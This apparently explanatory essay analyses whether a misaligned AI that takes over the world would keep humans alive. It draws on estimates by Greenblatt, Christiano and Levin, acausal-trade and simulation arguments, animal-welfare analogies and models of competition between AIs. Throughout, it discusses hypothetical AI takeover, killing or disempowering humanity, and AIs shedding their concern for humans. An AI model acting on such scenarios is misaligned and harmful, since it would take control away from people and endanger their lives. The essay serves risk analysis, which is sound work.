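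In the simplest case, an AI that spread through space might eventually meet aliens who valued humans and would give it something in return for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to these aliens. But he says people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't usually thinking of this, and that most versions of it involve a step most people would call death.

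Other proposals involve no contact between the parties. In acausal trade, each party predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction, as two people who can't communicate might each keep their side of a bargain that both can see is worthwhile. For example, humans who had kept control of their own AI, perhaps in another branch of the universe, might spend some of their resources on what a misaligned AI wanted, provided that it would spare the humans in its power.

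Christiano described a version that uses simulations. Successful humans could run simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have just taken over, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't one of them. If *q* is the chance that it is in such a test, *r* is the reward as a share of what it would otherwise own, and *c* is the cost of sparing, then kindness pays when

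*qr* > *c*

If *c* is one part in 60 billion, a chance of one in a million and a reward of one part in 10,000 would be enough, because their product is six times *c*.

The AI would have to accept the reasoning behind such a payment, however easy these sums make it look. Soares says one theory of this kind has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it. The reader who proposed the fixed penalty doubted that humans who succeeded elsewhere would have much to bargain with, because he expected them to be very rare if humanity fails here. He also thought aliens would have to be kind in an unusually specific way, minding the loss of these particular humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

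A third party could also offer something in return for harming humans. Greenblatt mentions that someone might use such harm as a threat, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone would care enough about a powerless population to do this.

An AI might spare humans to protect its reputation, even without an explicit reward. One commenter argued that an AI that had killed its makers would look untrustworthy to other superintelligences it met later, while sparing them would show that it cooperates and use few resources. Another replied that humans would be like rocks to a superintelligence, so destroying them would not harm its reputation for honesty.

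### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt has given the most detailed estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He includes among the deaths anyone altered beyond recognition without their informed consent. He calls his notes speculative and low-effort.

| Step | His estimate |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive | 85% |
| A small motivation exists but isn't enough | 20%, later 15% |
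| Industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| The AI actively wants to kill or transform people, and many die | 8% |
| The same, and everyone dies | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industry doesn't | 5% |
| Share of people the takeover kills on average, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 25% |
| **Extinction, from all causes** | **about 25%** |
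| **Average share of people who die, from all causes** | **about 50%** |

The first two steps give a 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt then lowers the chance that the motivation is not enough from 20% to 15%, because he sees a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly. This raises the result to about 72%. The remaining 28% is the chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity, which he rounds down to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

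The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds roughly 25 percentage points, so the expected share of people who die is about 50%.

The estimate depends mostly on the first figure in the table, which combines the chance that an AI would be slightly kind with the chance that others would compensate it for keeping humans alive. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50%, and later said he thought compensation was the more important reason for hope. If the two are independent, a combined chance of 85% requires about a 70% chance of adequate compensation.

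If a reader accepts Greenblatt's estimate for kindness but gives no weight to payment, the chance that a motivation to keep humans alive exists and is enough is 0.50 × 0.85, or about 43%. The chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity is then about 57%, twice Greenblatt's figure before rounding. An argument from how humans treat animals supports only the kindness estimate, so it can't justify his 25% by itself, even if it fully supports that estimate.

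The reader with the fixed penalty accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. He attributed only 1% to preferences from training and most of the rest to aliens. If the chance is 12%, the chance of mass death from industrial expansion is about 90%. Two people can therefore follow the same steps and reach nearly opposite answers because they disagree about one number, which nobody knows how to measure.

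### Other estimates

Christiano argued in 2023 that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not a 99% chance. In separate estimates that year, he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%, which again implies that about half of takeovers would do so. He warned that these numbers had only half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

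John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expected about 89% of people to die in an AI takeover. He doubts that an AI would kill a moderate share of humanity and then stop, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would either lose or decide to wipe them out. He compares this with fatal airliner crashes, where roughly half kill everyone aboard and few kill an intermediate share. Hospitals, power grids and armies also limit deaths, but once they collapse, deaths can rise very quickly.

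Levin also objects to assuming that an AI would carefully weigh how many galaxies it stands to gain or lose. He says today's models often turn against people when they lapse into a deluded or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. He put the overall chance that humans go extinct, or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, at 29%, and the chance that AI kills less than 1% of people at 63%.

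Levin's point about resistance is a good reason to expect fewer outcomes in the middle. It is weaker for an AI that takes control so thoroughly that nobody can fight back, and such an AI would also give up the least by sparing people. He thinks this case is unlikely because it requires an almost instant takeover by an AI that cares just enough to spare them.

| Writer | If misaligned AI takes over |
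|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Extinction about 25%; about 50% of people die on average |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Levin | About 89% of people die on average |
| Soares | No single figure, but he expects most people to die |

In 2023 Soares said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humans getting a small future, whether on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of their own. When Greenblatt published his estimate, Soares repeated his view that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted. He added that Greenblatt's apparent odds of aliens paying for human survival looked far too high for such a specific outcome. He thinks the chance of survival depends more on what exactly an AI cares about than on how much it cares.

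Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this size should rarely change what anyone does. People have ample reason to prevent an AI takeover whether it would kill a quarter of humanity or nine tenths of it.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano still worries about AI takeover, despite his arguments for human survival. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk, in Toronto in November 2026, he told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Two months earlier, he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

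In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thought the odds were roughly even if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but said the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He considered it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he thought the takeover would end human self-determination.

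In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He estimated about a one-in-three chance that the current path would lead to superintelligence within a year.

In 2023, Christiano thought an AI takeover had a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He also gives a takeover a 50% chance of happening in the next three years if AI development continues at full speed. If his 2023 estimate still holds, there would be about a 25% chance of a takeover killing billions in that time.

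## Would an AI that cared a little want for humans what they want for themselves?

Leaving humans alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a slight concern for them might be enough to make it do so. But an AI could devote a billionth of the universe to humans and still ruin their lives, if it wanted something for them that they didn't want for themselves. Soares's 2023 argument against Christiano relied mostly on this possibility.

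### The many meanings of pseudokindness

Soares thinks pseudokindness, or caring that existing weak agents get what they want, is too loose an idea to be reassuring. For example, an AI might grant people wishes, and only the most careful people would choose wishes that left them alive and well. He also asks whether an AI that served a baby's preferences would let it grow up, since no baby has asked to.

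What people choose often differs from what they say they want, and both might change if they thought for longer. A being's extrapolated volition is what it would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Soares thinks an AI would have to aim at something like this to do right by humans. He accepts that a superintelligence could work out which meaning of "what humans want" humans would approve of, but doubts that it would care about that meaning rather than one of the many others.

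The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists more ways for an AI to care about "free people getting what they want". Several roughly resemble ways people treat animals.

| What the AI does for people | What could go wrong | Something people do with animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish | Somebody wishes for the end of humanity | Feed a dog whenever it begs |
| Holds them to the values of the 2020s | Later generations can't outgrow old mistakes | Hold a breed to a written standard |
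| Lets them change, but steers the change | They become something they would have hated | Breed wolves into pugs |
| Keeps a small, managed population | Most people die, and the rest have no say | Run a zoo's breeding programme |
| Uploads them and leaves them alone | The first person to seize power keeps it for good | Fence off a reserve |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer their scenarios as illustrations and don't expect an AI to care about humans in any of these ways.

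A long list of ways for care to go wrong doesn't show how likely any of them is. One commenter argued that not wanting to die is such a simple and deeply held preference that almost any measure of what people want should include it. This seems right. Granting wishes could kill everyone only if the AI let one person's wish override the wish of billions to go on living, and that would be a strange way to care about what people want.

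Another commenter said that if he were afraid of getting some aliens' preferences wrong, he would leave them alone. Leaving people alone doesn't require a theory of what they really want. It means leaving them to their own wars and diseases, but humanity has survived those so far.

### Improving the fish

Soares doubts that even humans are pseudokind, since he would rather improve the fish than simply satisfy them. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would likewise rather teach it the meaning of friendship than fulfil its wishes or leave it to mature by itself.

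Soares's objection applies however much of its resources the AI is willing to use on humans. An agent that sets aside a trillionth of its resources for weaker beings may find that the same amount could get it something similar that it likes better. Changing the fish to suit its own preferences might take no more resources than satisfying them, so showing that humans could be satisfied with few resources doesn't answer the objection.

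Christiano replied that ordinary people don't behave like this. If they are trying to help some creatures and the creatures hate the help, they try something else. He thought some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they do, might go ahead with a plan that its beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual.

Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk, has preferences about as coherent as human ones, and is waiting for humans to arrive. One member thinks the humans will probably let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will transform their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano clearly found the first prediction more believable. He argued that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually respect their autonomy too, and that they can avoid killing someone without extrapolating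 that person's volition.

Soares said he was picturing creatures with inconsistent preferences, not creatures that hated the help. They agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He noted that plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if someone gave them the power. Consulting people lets them refuse help, but they may still accept help they should have refused.

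Soares conceded a small point to Christiano, that an AI might alter existing humans to suit its tastes instead of killing them. This moved part of the dispute from whether people would survive to what would happen to them. Soares thought an AI might also confine people and give them power before they were wise enough to use it well.

Something close to Christiano's thought experiment has happened between groups of people. From the late nineteenth century, the United States sent Native American children to boarding schools, and many of the people in charge believed they were helping. Richard Pratt, who founded the best-known school in 1879, wanted to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Schools cut the children's hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. Officials sometimes withheld food rations from parents who objected. A federal investigation has counted at least 973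 children who died at the schools.

The parents could talk and said no, so Christiano's ordinary helper would have stopped. But most of the children survived, and Christiano claimed only that kindness would avoid outcomes as bad as death.

### What people do to animals they care about

Few animals get more affection than pedigree dogs. Breeders gave pugs and bulldogs the flat, babyish faces that people find hard to resist, and as a result many of these dogs struggle to breathe. In a British survey published in 2010, more than four in five bulldog litters were delivered by caesarean. Packer, Hendricks and Burn (2012) studied 31 dogs with the breathing disorder that short muzzles cause, and the owners of 58% of them said their dog had no breathing problem.

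Those owners cared about their dogs, and many had taken them to a vet hospital. But breeders had bred the dogs to suit human taste, and the owners had come to see the snorting as normal. Of all the ways people treat animals, this is the closest to what Soares fears from an AI that cares only a little about humans.

Breeding changes only an animal's descendants. People have much less power to remake an animal that already exists, so we can't tell from the record how far they would go if they could. They do crop dogs' ears, dock their tails and remove cats' claws, mostly to suit themselves.

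Owners can also harm pets by giving them what they want. American vets class more than half of pet dogs and cats as overweight, and the animals wanted the extra treats they were given.

Neutering is harder to judge. It prevents litters that nobody would take in, and it saves owners trouble. Most American owners have their dogs neutered, while Norwegian law generally forbids neutering a healthy dog without a special reason, so people who care about dogs disagree about whether it is good for them. Unlike dogs, humans can have an opinion about never having children, and most would consider compulsory sterilization a terrible wrong however comfortable their lives were. Soares describes the pleasant future that a pseudokind AI might allow as "ultimately-childless".

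Zoos care for animals partly as members of a population. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European breeding programme. Other zoos had offered to take him. The zoo could have prevented his birth with contraceptives, but it wanted its giraffes to be able to raise young, as they would in the wild. So the zoo considered what giraffes want, but it put the population ahead of Marius's interest in staying alive.

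Space is a problem too. Clubb and Mason found in 2003 that a typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the bear's smallest range in the wild. They also found that carnivores with large natural ranges paced more in captivity and lost more of their young. A millionth of the universe would be ample for humans, but only if they could use it as they wanted.

Conservationists also kill some animals for the sake of others. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years, because they are crowding out the rarer northern spotted owl. The plan serves the spotted owls and the people who want that species to survive. An AI that cared about humanity the way conservationists care about a species could kill nearly everyone and still preserve the species.

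Some people would like to change wild nature. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 2010 that the suffering carnivorous species cause gives humans reason to want them to die out, if this could happen without wrecking ecosystems. This might benefit gazelles but not lions. Most people find the idea outrageous, which supports Christiano's view of ordinary helpers. But people have never had the means to do it, so they have never had to decide whether they would.

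### Asking the hens

Animal-welfare science is the best evidence for Christiano's view, because its researchers try to find out what the animals themselves want. In 1965 a British government committee advised against using thin hexagonal wire for the floors of hen cages because it looked uncomfortable. When Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the thin wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended.

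Later researchers measured how much an animal wants something by making the animal work for it. A hen about to lay will push through a heavily weighted door to reach a nest, much as a hungry hen will to reach food. As the number of panel presses needed for each reward rises, pigs keep pressing longer for food than for the company of another pig.

This research changed how people keep hens. The European Union has banned bare cages since 2012, and the cages that remain legal must include a nest, perches and litter. As Christiano expects of helpers, people consulted the hens, found that a well-meant guess was wrong, and gave them something they had shown they wanted. But people took the hens' preferences into account only as long as this didn't raise the price of eggs much, and they still kept hens in cages and killed them when they laid fewer eggs.

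Experiments can show which of two floors a hen prefers, but not what she thinks about vaccination. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a much more extreme version of this difficulty. He imagines humans who exist to serve ants and asks what the ants could have told them to do that would have turned out well.

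Conitzer imagines three ways humans might look after ants and finds none fully satisfactory. If the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and whole colonies die. If they treat the ant hill as sacred, they fill Mars with laboratories to protect it and never let the ants leave Earth, though some might have liked to. If they try to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, they end up with a council that argues over theories of ant preferences and flies some ants around at close to the speed of light.

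The humans Conitzer describes are devoted to the ants, so the difficulty would remain even if an AI cared enormously about people. But people are in a better position than ants because they know there are things they don't understand, and they can choose in advance whom to trust with decisions about those things, as patients do before an operation.

### Care that its recipients can correct

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the online debate, thinks humans took a long time to learn to care well even for other humans. He argues that a medieval person who suddenly gained the power of a superintelligence would probably have made their loved ones miserable. In his view, people learned to care better because generations of victims of bad care objected, and philosophers and scientists took their complaints into account. He thinks that for this to happen, the people receiving care had to be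 able to force the people giving it to listen.

Ruthenis doesn't think any known way of training AI supplies nearly as much correction. He therefore expects an AI to care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures, not the way they care about friends. Someone who loves their country's culture but could rewrite every detail of it would probably change a lot, and others who loved the original might hate the result.

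The history of deaf education fits his argument. At a congress in Milan in 1880, teachers of the deaf, nearly all of them hearing, voted to teach speech instead of sign language. They meant well, but many schools then forbade children to sign. Deaf people kept their languages alive and objected to the policy for 130 years before the same series of congresses formally rejected the Milan resolutions in 2010.

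Animals can't campaign for themselves, but their treatment has sometimes improved because people spoke up for them. Purebred Cavalier King Charles spaniels often have heart disease and skulls too small for their brains, and in 2023 an animal protection society persuaded Norway's Supreme Court that breeding them broke the animal welfare law. The society could do this because it had standing with other humans. Humans under a single superintelligence would have no one in that position to speak for them, though they might if there were many AIs and some cared about humans more than others did.

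Humans can still correct AI today. In April 2025, users complained that OpenAI's updated GPT-4o model flattered them and praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But the company said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably helped cause the problem. Users had rewarded flattery one answer at a time and disliked the overall result, which is a small version of the process that worries Soares.

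This kind of correction works because OpenAI wants to keep its customers and can still change its models. People might lose that influence without a dramatic takeover. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarizes an argument by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors that humans could gradually hand over power, until the economy, the state and culture hardly depend on them and serve their interests less and less.

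After a takeover, people could still tell an AI what they wanted, but they couldn't make it comply. Ruthenis is right that human care has relied on that kind of power. Losing it might matter less if the AI already wanted to know what people wanted, since a superintelligence could listen to every complaint with almost no effort. The hens had no power over anyone either, and researchers still found out which floor they liked. But the researchers had to want to find out, and farmers had kept hens for thousands of years before anyone ran the test.

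### Survival, good treatment and self-government

An AI that cared a little about people could keep them alive without giving them a life they would call good, or give them a good life without letting them govern themselves. A pug with a devoted owner survives and gets plenty of affection, but it has trouble breathing and has no say in how it lives. The Sentinelese survive and govern themselves, but they don't have modern medicine.

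*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay from the same online debate, predicts that if AI cared slightly about humans, they would survive and be treated well but would not control the future. It argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity going at all would have no reason to do it badly, because it would be skilled enough to give people good lives with few resources. But people would hold only a sliver of the universe's matter, so they could never become the equals of the AIs that held the rest.

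The essay compares such an AI to humans who discovered a civilization of intelligent octopuses and wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if they could easily prevent that. This is a fair guess about humans, but it assumes that the AI would have the right kind of concern, which Soares disputes. Breeders' skill has not spared pugs from poor health, because breeders used it to produce the face they wanted.

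Yudkowsky and Soares think survival alone shouldn't be much comfort. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare building superintelligence now to drinking poison. A brilliant doctor might save the drinker's life but leave him paralysed from the neck down, and nobody would consider that chance a reason to drink the poison.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a powerful AI even if it treated them well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if humans were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's theory that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices without having to answer to their interests, even if that power is never used. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow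 writes, and he expects people to spend their lives trying to please the AI, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

Sparrow argues that even if a truly friendly AI never wanted to interfere, people would still depend on what it wanted, since they could do nothing if it changed its mind. By this standard, people are free only if they can contest a decision and ultimately overthrow whoever made it. Hardly any arrangement with a superintelligence could meet it. That is a strong reason not to build one, but the standard doesn't help much in comparing the lives people might lead under one.

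Self-government in daily life is a lower standard, and people have sometimes granted it to others who were completely in their power. India could take over North Sentinel Island, so the Sentinelese are not free in Pettit's sense, yet nobody tells them how to live. An AI could treat humans similarly, with at least one exception. It would almost certainly stop them from building another superintelligence, which would require it to keep watching them.

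## Does concern for the weak survive more power, reflection and competition?

An AI that at first treated humans well could later stop, because it reconsidered its values after taking power or because it had to compete with AIs that devoted no resources to humans. Human history provides some evidence on both possibilities, since people have grown far more powerful, argued about animals for centuries and competed with one another throughout.

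### Habryka's argument from reflection

Habryka thinks an AI about as capable as humans might care what existing weak beings want, though he considers even this unlikely. He doubts the concern would last through reflection, in which the AI would revise its values as it thought longer and learned more.

One of his reasons is that it is hard to justify favouring beings just because they already exist. An agent that could create any mind might find others it would rather be kind to. Habryka thinks he would probably end up giving the beings alive in 2022 no priority over possible beings that seemed better to him. An AI might similarly direct its kindness at an idealized human. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be something much better than any person at producing internet text.

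Habryka also expects ideas such as "agent" and "preference" to turn out to be confused. He imagines someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those people do nothing because they no longer think in terms of gods, not because they have become harsher. He thinks concern for what a rat wants might fade in the same way, because he isn't sure what it means for a rat to want something.

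The comparison with gods seems too strong. People stopped making offerings to rain gods because they decided the gods didn't exist, but an AI could find "preference" a crude idea without doubting that humans exist.

But reflection can also change an agent's view of who counts. Commenters on the 2026 essay *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* discussed Yudkowsky's view that most animals probably have no experiences, because they lack a model of themselves. Like most people, he thinks suffering is bad, but his theory of consciousness leaves most animals out. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might be unsure whether humans are truly conscious.

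### Would people really discard their concern?

Christiano replied that Habryka was making a prediction about humans that most people would find hard to believe. He didn't think humanity would discard 99% of its kindness to existing beings given enough time to reflect. He thought Habryka expected everyone to end up like a utilitarian who counts possible beings equally with existing ones and won't spare even a trillionth for those that exist.

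Habryka's conclusion wouldn't follow even if an AI lost 99% of its concern for humans. If the AI started with a concern worth a millionth of its resources, a hundred-millionth would remain. That is 600 times the share of resources that a patient AI with no rivals would lose from a month's delay. To support the conclusion, reflection would have to remove nearly all of that remainder too, or redirect the concern to other beings, which is what Habryka mainly expects.

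Greenblatt could imagine deciding, after long thought, that copies of himself should stop existing so that something better could use the resources. He would accept this for himself because he trusts his own considered judgement, but he would still want to keep alive people who didn't want to die. He also expected many people to make binding commitments before they had finished reflecting, so their present values could shape the future even if they later changed their minds.

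Some people who care deeply about animals reason as Habryka predicts. One reader of the 2023 exchange said he would spend much of his own money to end factory farming, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. That is different from being willing to kill the chickens alive today. The 2026 essay suggests redesigning wild animals as peaceful herbivores, or making them unable to feel. But its author worries that most people would copy nature as it is, which fits Christiano's view of ordinary people better.

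### Can an agent protect its own concern?

Another participant argued that an agent won't reflect in a way that it foresees will lead to a result that horrifies it, so an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development towards something recognizably kind. Similarly, someone else argued that if one part of a mind preferred to respect weak beings, that preference would influence how the mind revised its other values.

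Habryka answered that the result would horrify humans, but the AI would approve of it. He gave the example of people who had reasoned their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Their reasoning horrified him, but they were happy with each step.

Steering can protect a concern from changes the agent can foresee and would reject. It works less well against a long series of small changes that each look like an improvement. An AI worried about this could permanently set aside a trillionth of its resources for existing humans before reflecting further, much as people put money in a trust. But it would have to want to bind its future self, and Habryka argues that it might see no reason to.

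The exact meaning of kindness may also matter less than Habryka thinks. One reply argued that some options are good under most of the meanings that "preferences of weak agents" might have. For example, people could disagree for years about whether a fish's pleasure or its natural way of life matters more, and still agree not to poison the river. Leaving humans alive would be a similar choice, unless the AI had concluded that only better beings that could exist but don't deserved its kindness.

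### Two centuries of growing power

Growing power over animals has increased both protection and harm. Britain's cruelty law of 1822 covered cattle and other livestock, while a British law of 2022 recognizes octopuses and crabs as sentient. Protected areas covered less than 2% of the world's land in 1962 and cover nearly 18% today. Over roughly the same period, the number of land animals that people slaughter each year rose from about eight billion to nearly 88 billion, or from fewer than three per person to about eleven.

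As people grew richer, they could afford both nature reserves and more chicken. They came to care about more species, but that concern didn't grow much stronger relative to their desire to eat meat. American officials don't apply the 1958 federal law on humane slaughter to chickens.

This suggests that a small concern needn't shrink as its holder becomes more powerful, at least while somebody keeps campaigning for the weak.

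### Meat purchases after an ethics class

Researchers have tested the effects of an hour or so of reflection, though nobody can observe a thousand years of it. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer enrolled 1,332 students from four philosophy classes at a Californian university. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video at home. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity. They then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

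Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that had studied charity. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change in purchases, while his two co-authors had expected a fall.

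The fall lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating a little less meat, and only one student seemed to have turned vegetarian. The researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, 10% of those who used them bought a meal without meat. Only a third of the students redeemed their vouchers, so this part could easily have missed a small effect.

Vegetarians led all the discussions about meat, so the students might have been responding to them rather than to the argument. To test this, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer used both vegetarian and meat-eating instructors in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% among 113 students who had taken the class, and hardly changed among 226 who had not. Students with meat-eating instructors cut back about as much as those with vegetarian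 ones. Purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who had watched a film with factory-farm footage, and from 30% to 25% among those who had not, though the latter drop was barely significant. The pandemic prevented a longer follow-up.

In a similar experiment, economics students heard a talk about meat's effects on health and the climate, and the share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the share had returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But a later analysis, covering three years and more than 100,000 meals, found a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The talk wasn't about animals, so concern for them may have had little to do with the change.

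The wider evidence on changing diets is discouraging. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of a review of randomized trials, concludes that no method has been well validated for reducing total consumption of meat and animal products. Cutting red and processed meat seems easier, but people who switch to chicken may cause more animals to suffer. Two outside evaluators were critical of the review overall and wanted a more systematic approach (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

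So a little reflection seems to have made students act on their concern slightly more, at least for a while. But their instructors had assigned only an article that argued against eating meat, so this was partly a test of persuasion. Studying philosophy for longer doesn't reliably have the same effect. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, yet they report eating it about as often. No one asked the students whether existing chickens matter more than better beings that someone could create, which is the question Habryka thinks would change their minds.

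### Two votes on farm animals

In 2018, 62.7% of California voters approved Proposition 12, a law on how much space farmers must give hens, breeding pigs and calves. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, on a turnout of 52.3%, according to Swissinfo.

Proposition 12 banned particular kinds of confinement, including cages for laying hens. It tightened a measure that Californians had passed in 2008 with 63% of the vote, according to KQED. Officials had ruled that farmers could comply with the earlier law by using roomier cages. Support therefore hardly changed in ten years, although the second law was stricter.

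The Swiss proposal was much broader, though farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt. An opponent quoted in Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price crisis* (2022) expected prices of animal products to rise by 20% to 40% on average. The government also warned of higher costs and said the plan would breach trade agreements. PoultryMed's *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022) reports that only one of the 26 cantons, the city of Basel, voted in favour.

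The Swiss didn't necessarily care less about animals than Californians did. The Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative* page describes the country's existing animal protection laws as among the strictest in the world, so voters were deciding whether to go further. Both results are consistent with people being willing to pay something for animal welfare, but not a great deal. However, two votes are too few to separate the effect of price from differences in existing law, campaigning and national politics.

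Proposition 12 also bans the sale of out-of-state food that doesn't meet its standards, as CBS News' *Proposition 12, Farm Animal Space Minimum, Passes* (2018) explains, and the Swiss plan would have applied to imports. Without such rules, a farmer who gave hens more space could lose customers to one who didn't. Competition can therefore stop people from acting on a concern that most of them share, unless they agree on rules that bind everyone.

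### If cruelty merely stops paying

Factory farming could end without people caring any more about animals than they do now. The 2026 essay predicts that factory farming will disappear because meat doesn't need a brain that can suffer, so the best way to produce it is unlikely to involve suffering. The essay argues that people like meat and dislike cruelty, so they would have no reason to keep the cruelty once they could get equally good meat without it.

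This is plausible, but it would tell us little about whether concern had grown. If the Swiss banned factory farming after brainless meat became cheaper than chicken, they would be giving up almost nothing. It would be much better evidence if they voted for the same ban while it still raised prices by 30%. Brainless meat would also remove the main reason for keeping chickens, so their numbers would probably collapse, as the numbers of farm horses did.

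The author estimates that a future with flourishing humans but hardly any of today's animals would be at least 90% as good as one with them. A commenter applied the same reasoning to AIs, which he called "Minds". A Mind might think that a future with flourishing Minds but hardly any humans would be 90% as good as one with humans, and perhaps safer.

### Competition between AIs

One participant in the online debate argued that if many AIs existed and only some cared slightly about humans, competition would tend to remove that concern. The AIs best at seizing resources and building successors like themselves would come to dominate, much as successful genes spread, and concern for humans would help with neither. Another participant expected AIs to modify themselves to stop wasting resources on humans.

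Christiano's point that selection barely acts against tiny amounts of kindness was about how minds become kind in the first place, but it also applies to AIs competing after a takeover. Suppose two AIs start out equal and reinvest everything they produce, except that one spends a share *k* on humans. When its rival has grown by a factor of *F*, the kinder AI's size relative to the rival is

*F*^(−*k*)

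The kinder AI falls to half its rival's size only after the rival has doubled 1/*k* times. If *k* is a millionth, that takes a million doublings. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. Growing from there to the output of 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars, each as bright as the Sun, would take only about 115 doublings.

| Share spent on humans | Kinder AI's size relative to its rival after 115 doublings |
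|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| One millionth | 99.99% |

In this model, competition ruins a generous AI but hardly affects one with a small concern. That supports Christiano's view, as long as sparing humans takes only a small, steady share of the AI's resources.

However, it may work more like a delay at the start. An AI that spent a month moving people into shelters would fall behind a rival that didn't, by an amount that depends on how fast they were growing. If both doubled in size every year, the kinder AI would end up 6% smaller than its rival. If they doubled every month, it would be half its rival's size, and if they doubled every week, about a twentieth. A competing AI could therefore lose nearly everything from a month's delay, especially if its larger rival could attack it, while a lone AI would lose one part in 60 billion.

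A patient AI might copy its ruthless rivals and postpone any kindness until it was safe. This could work for building nature reserves around distant stars, but humans need a breathable atmosphere in the meantime, unless the AI keeps them only as uploads. Copying rivals also fails if they value expansion for its own sake, since they may use up resources faster than a patient AI would be willing to.

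### When competition stops mattering

Competition would stop eroding concern for humans if one AI got so far ahead that no rival could catch up. That AI could accept a delay of a month or even a year without losing its lead. But human survival would then depend entirely on the AI's values and on how reflection affected them.

AIs could also agree to stop racing. They might divide up resources, check each other's code or merge their goals. The participant who raised the problem of selection would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to do this, since racing wastes resources for everyone. He was less sure how many generations of AIs would come first, which matters because concern for the weak could disappear before they reached an agreement.

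Humans have reached such agreements, but often late. Governments agreed to stop commercial whaling only after whalers had killed most of the valuable whales. AIs might do better if they could prove to one another that they would keep their promises. Then only one powerful AI would need to care about humans, because it could offer the others a little of its share in return for leaving the Earth alone. They would have to reach the agreement before their industry made the planet uninhabitable.
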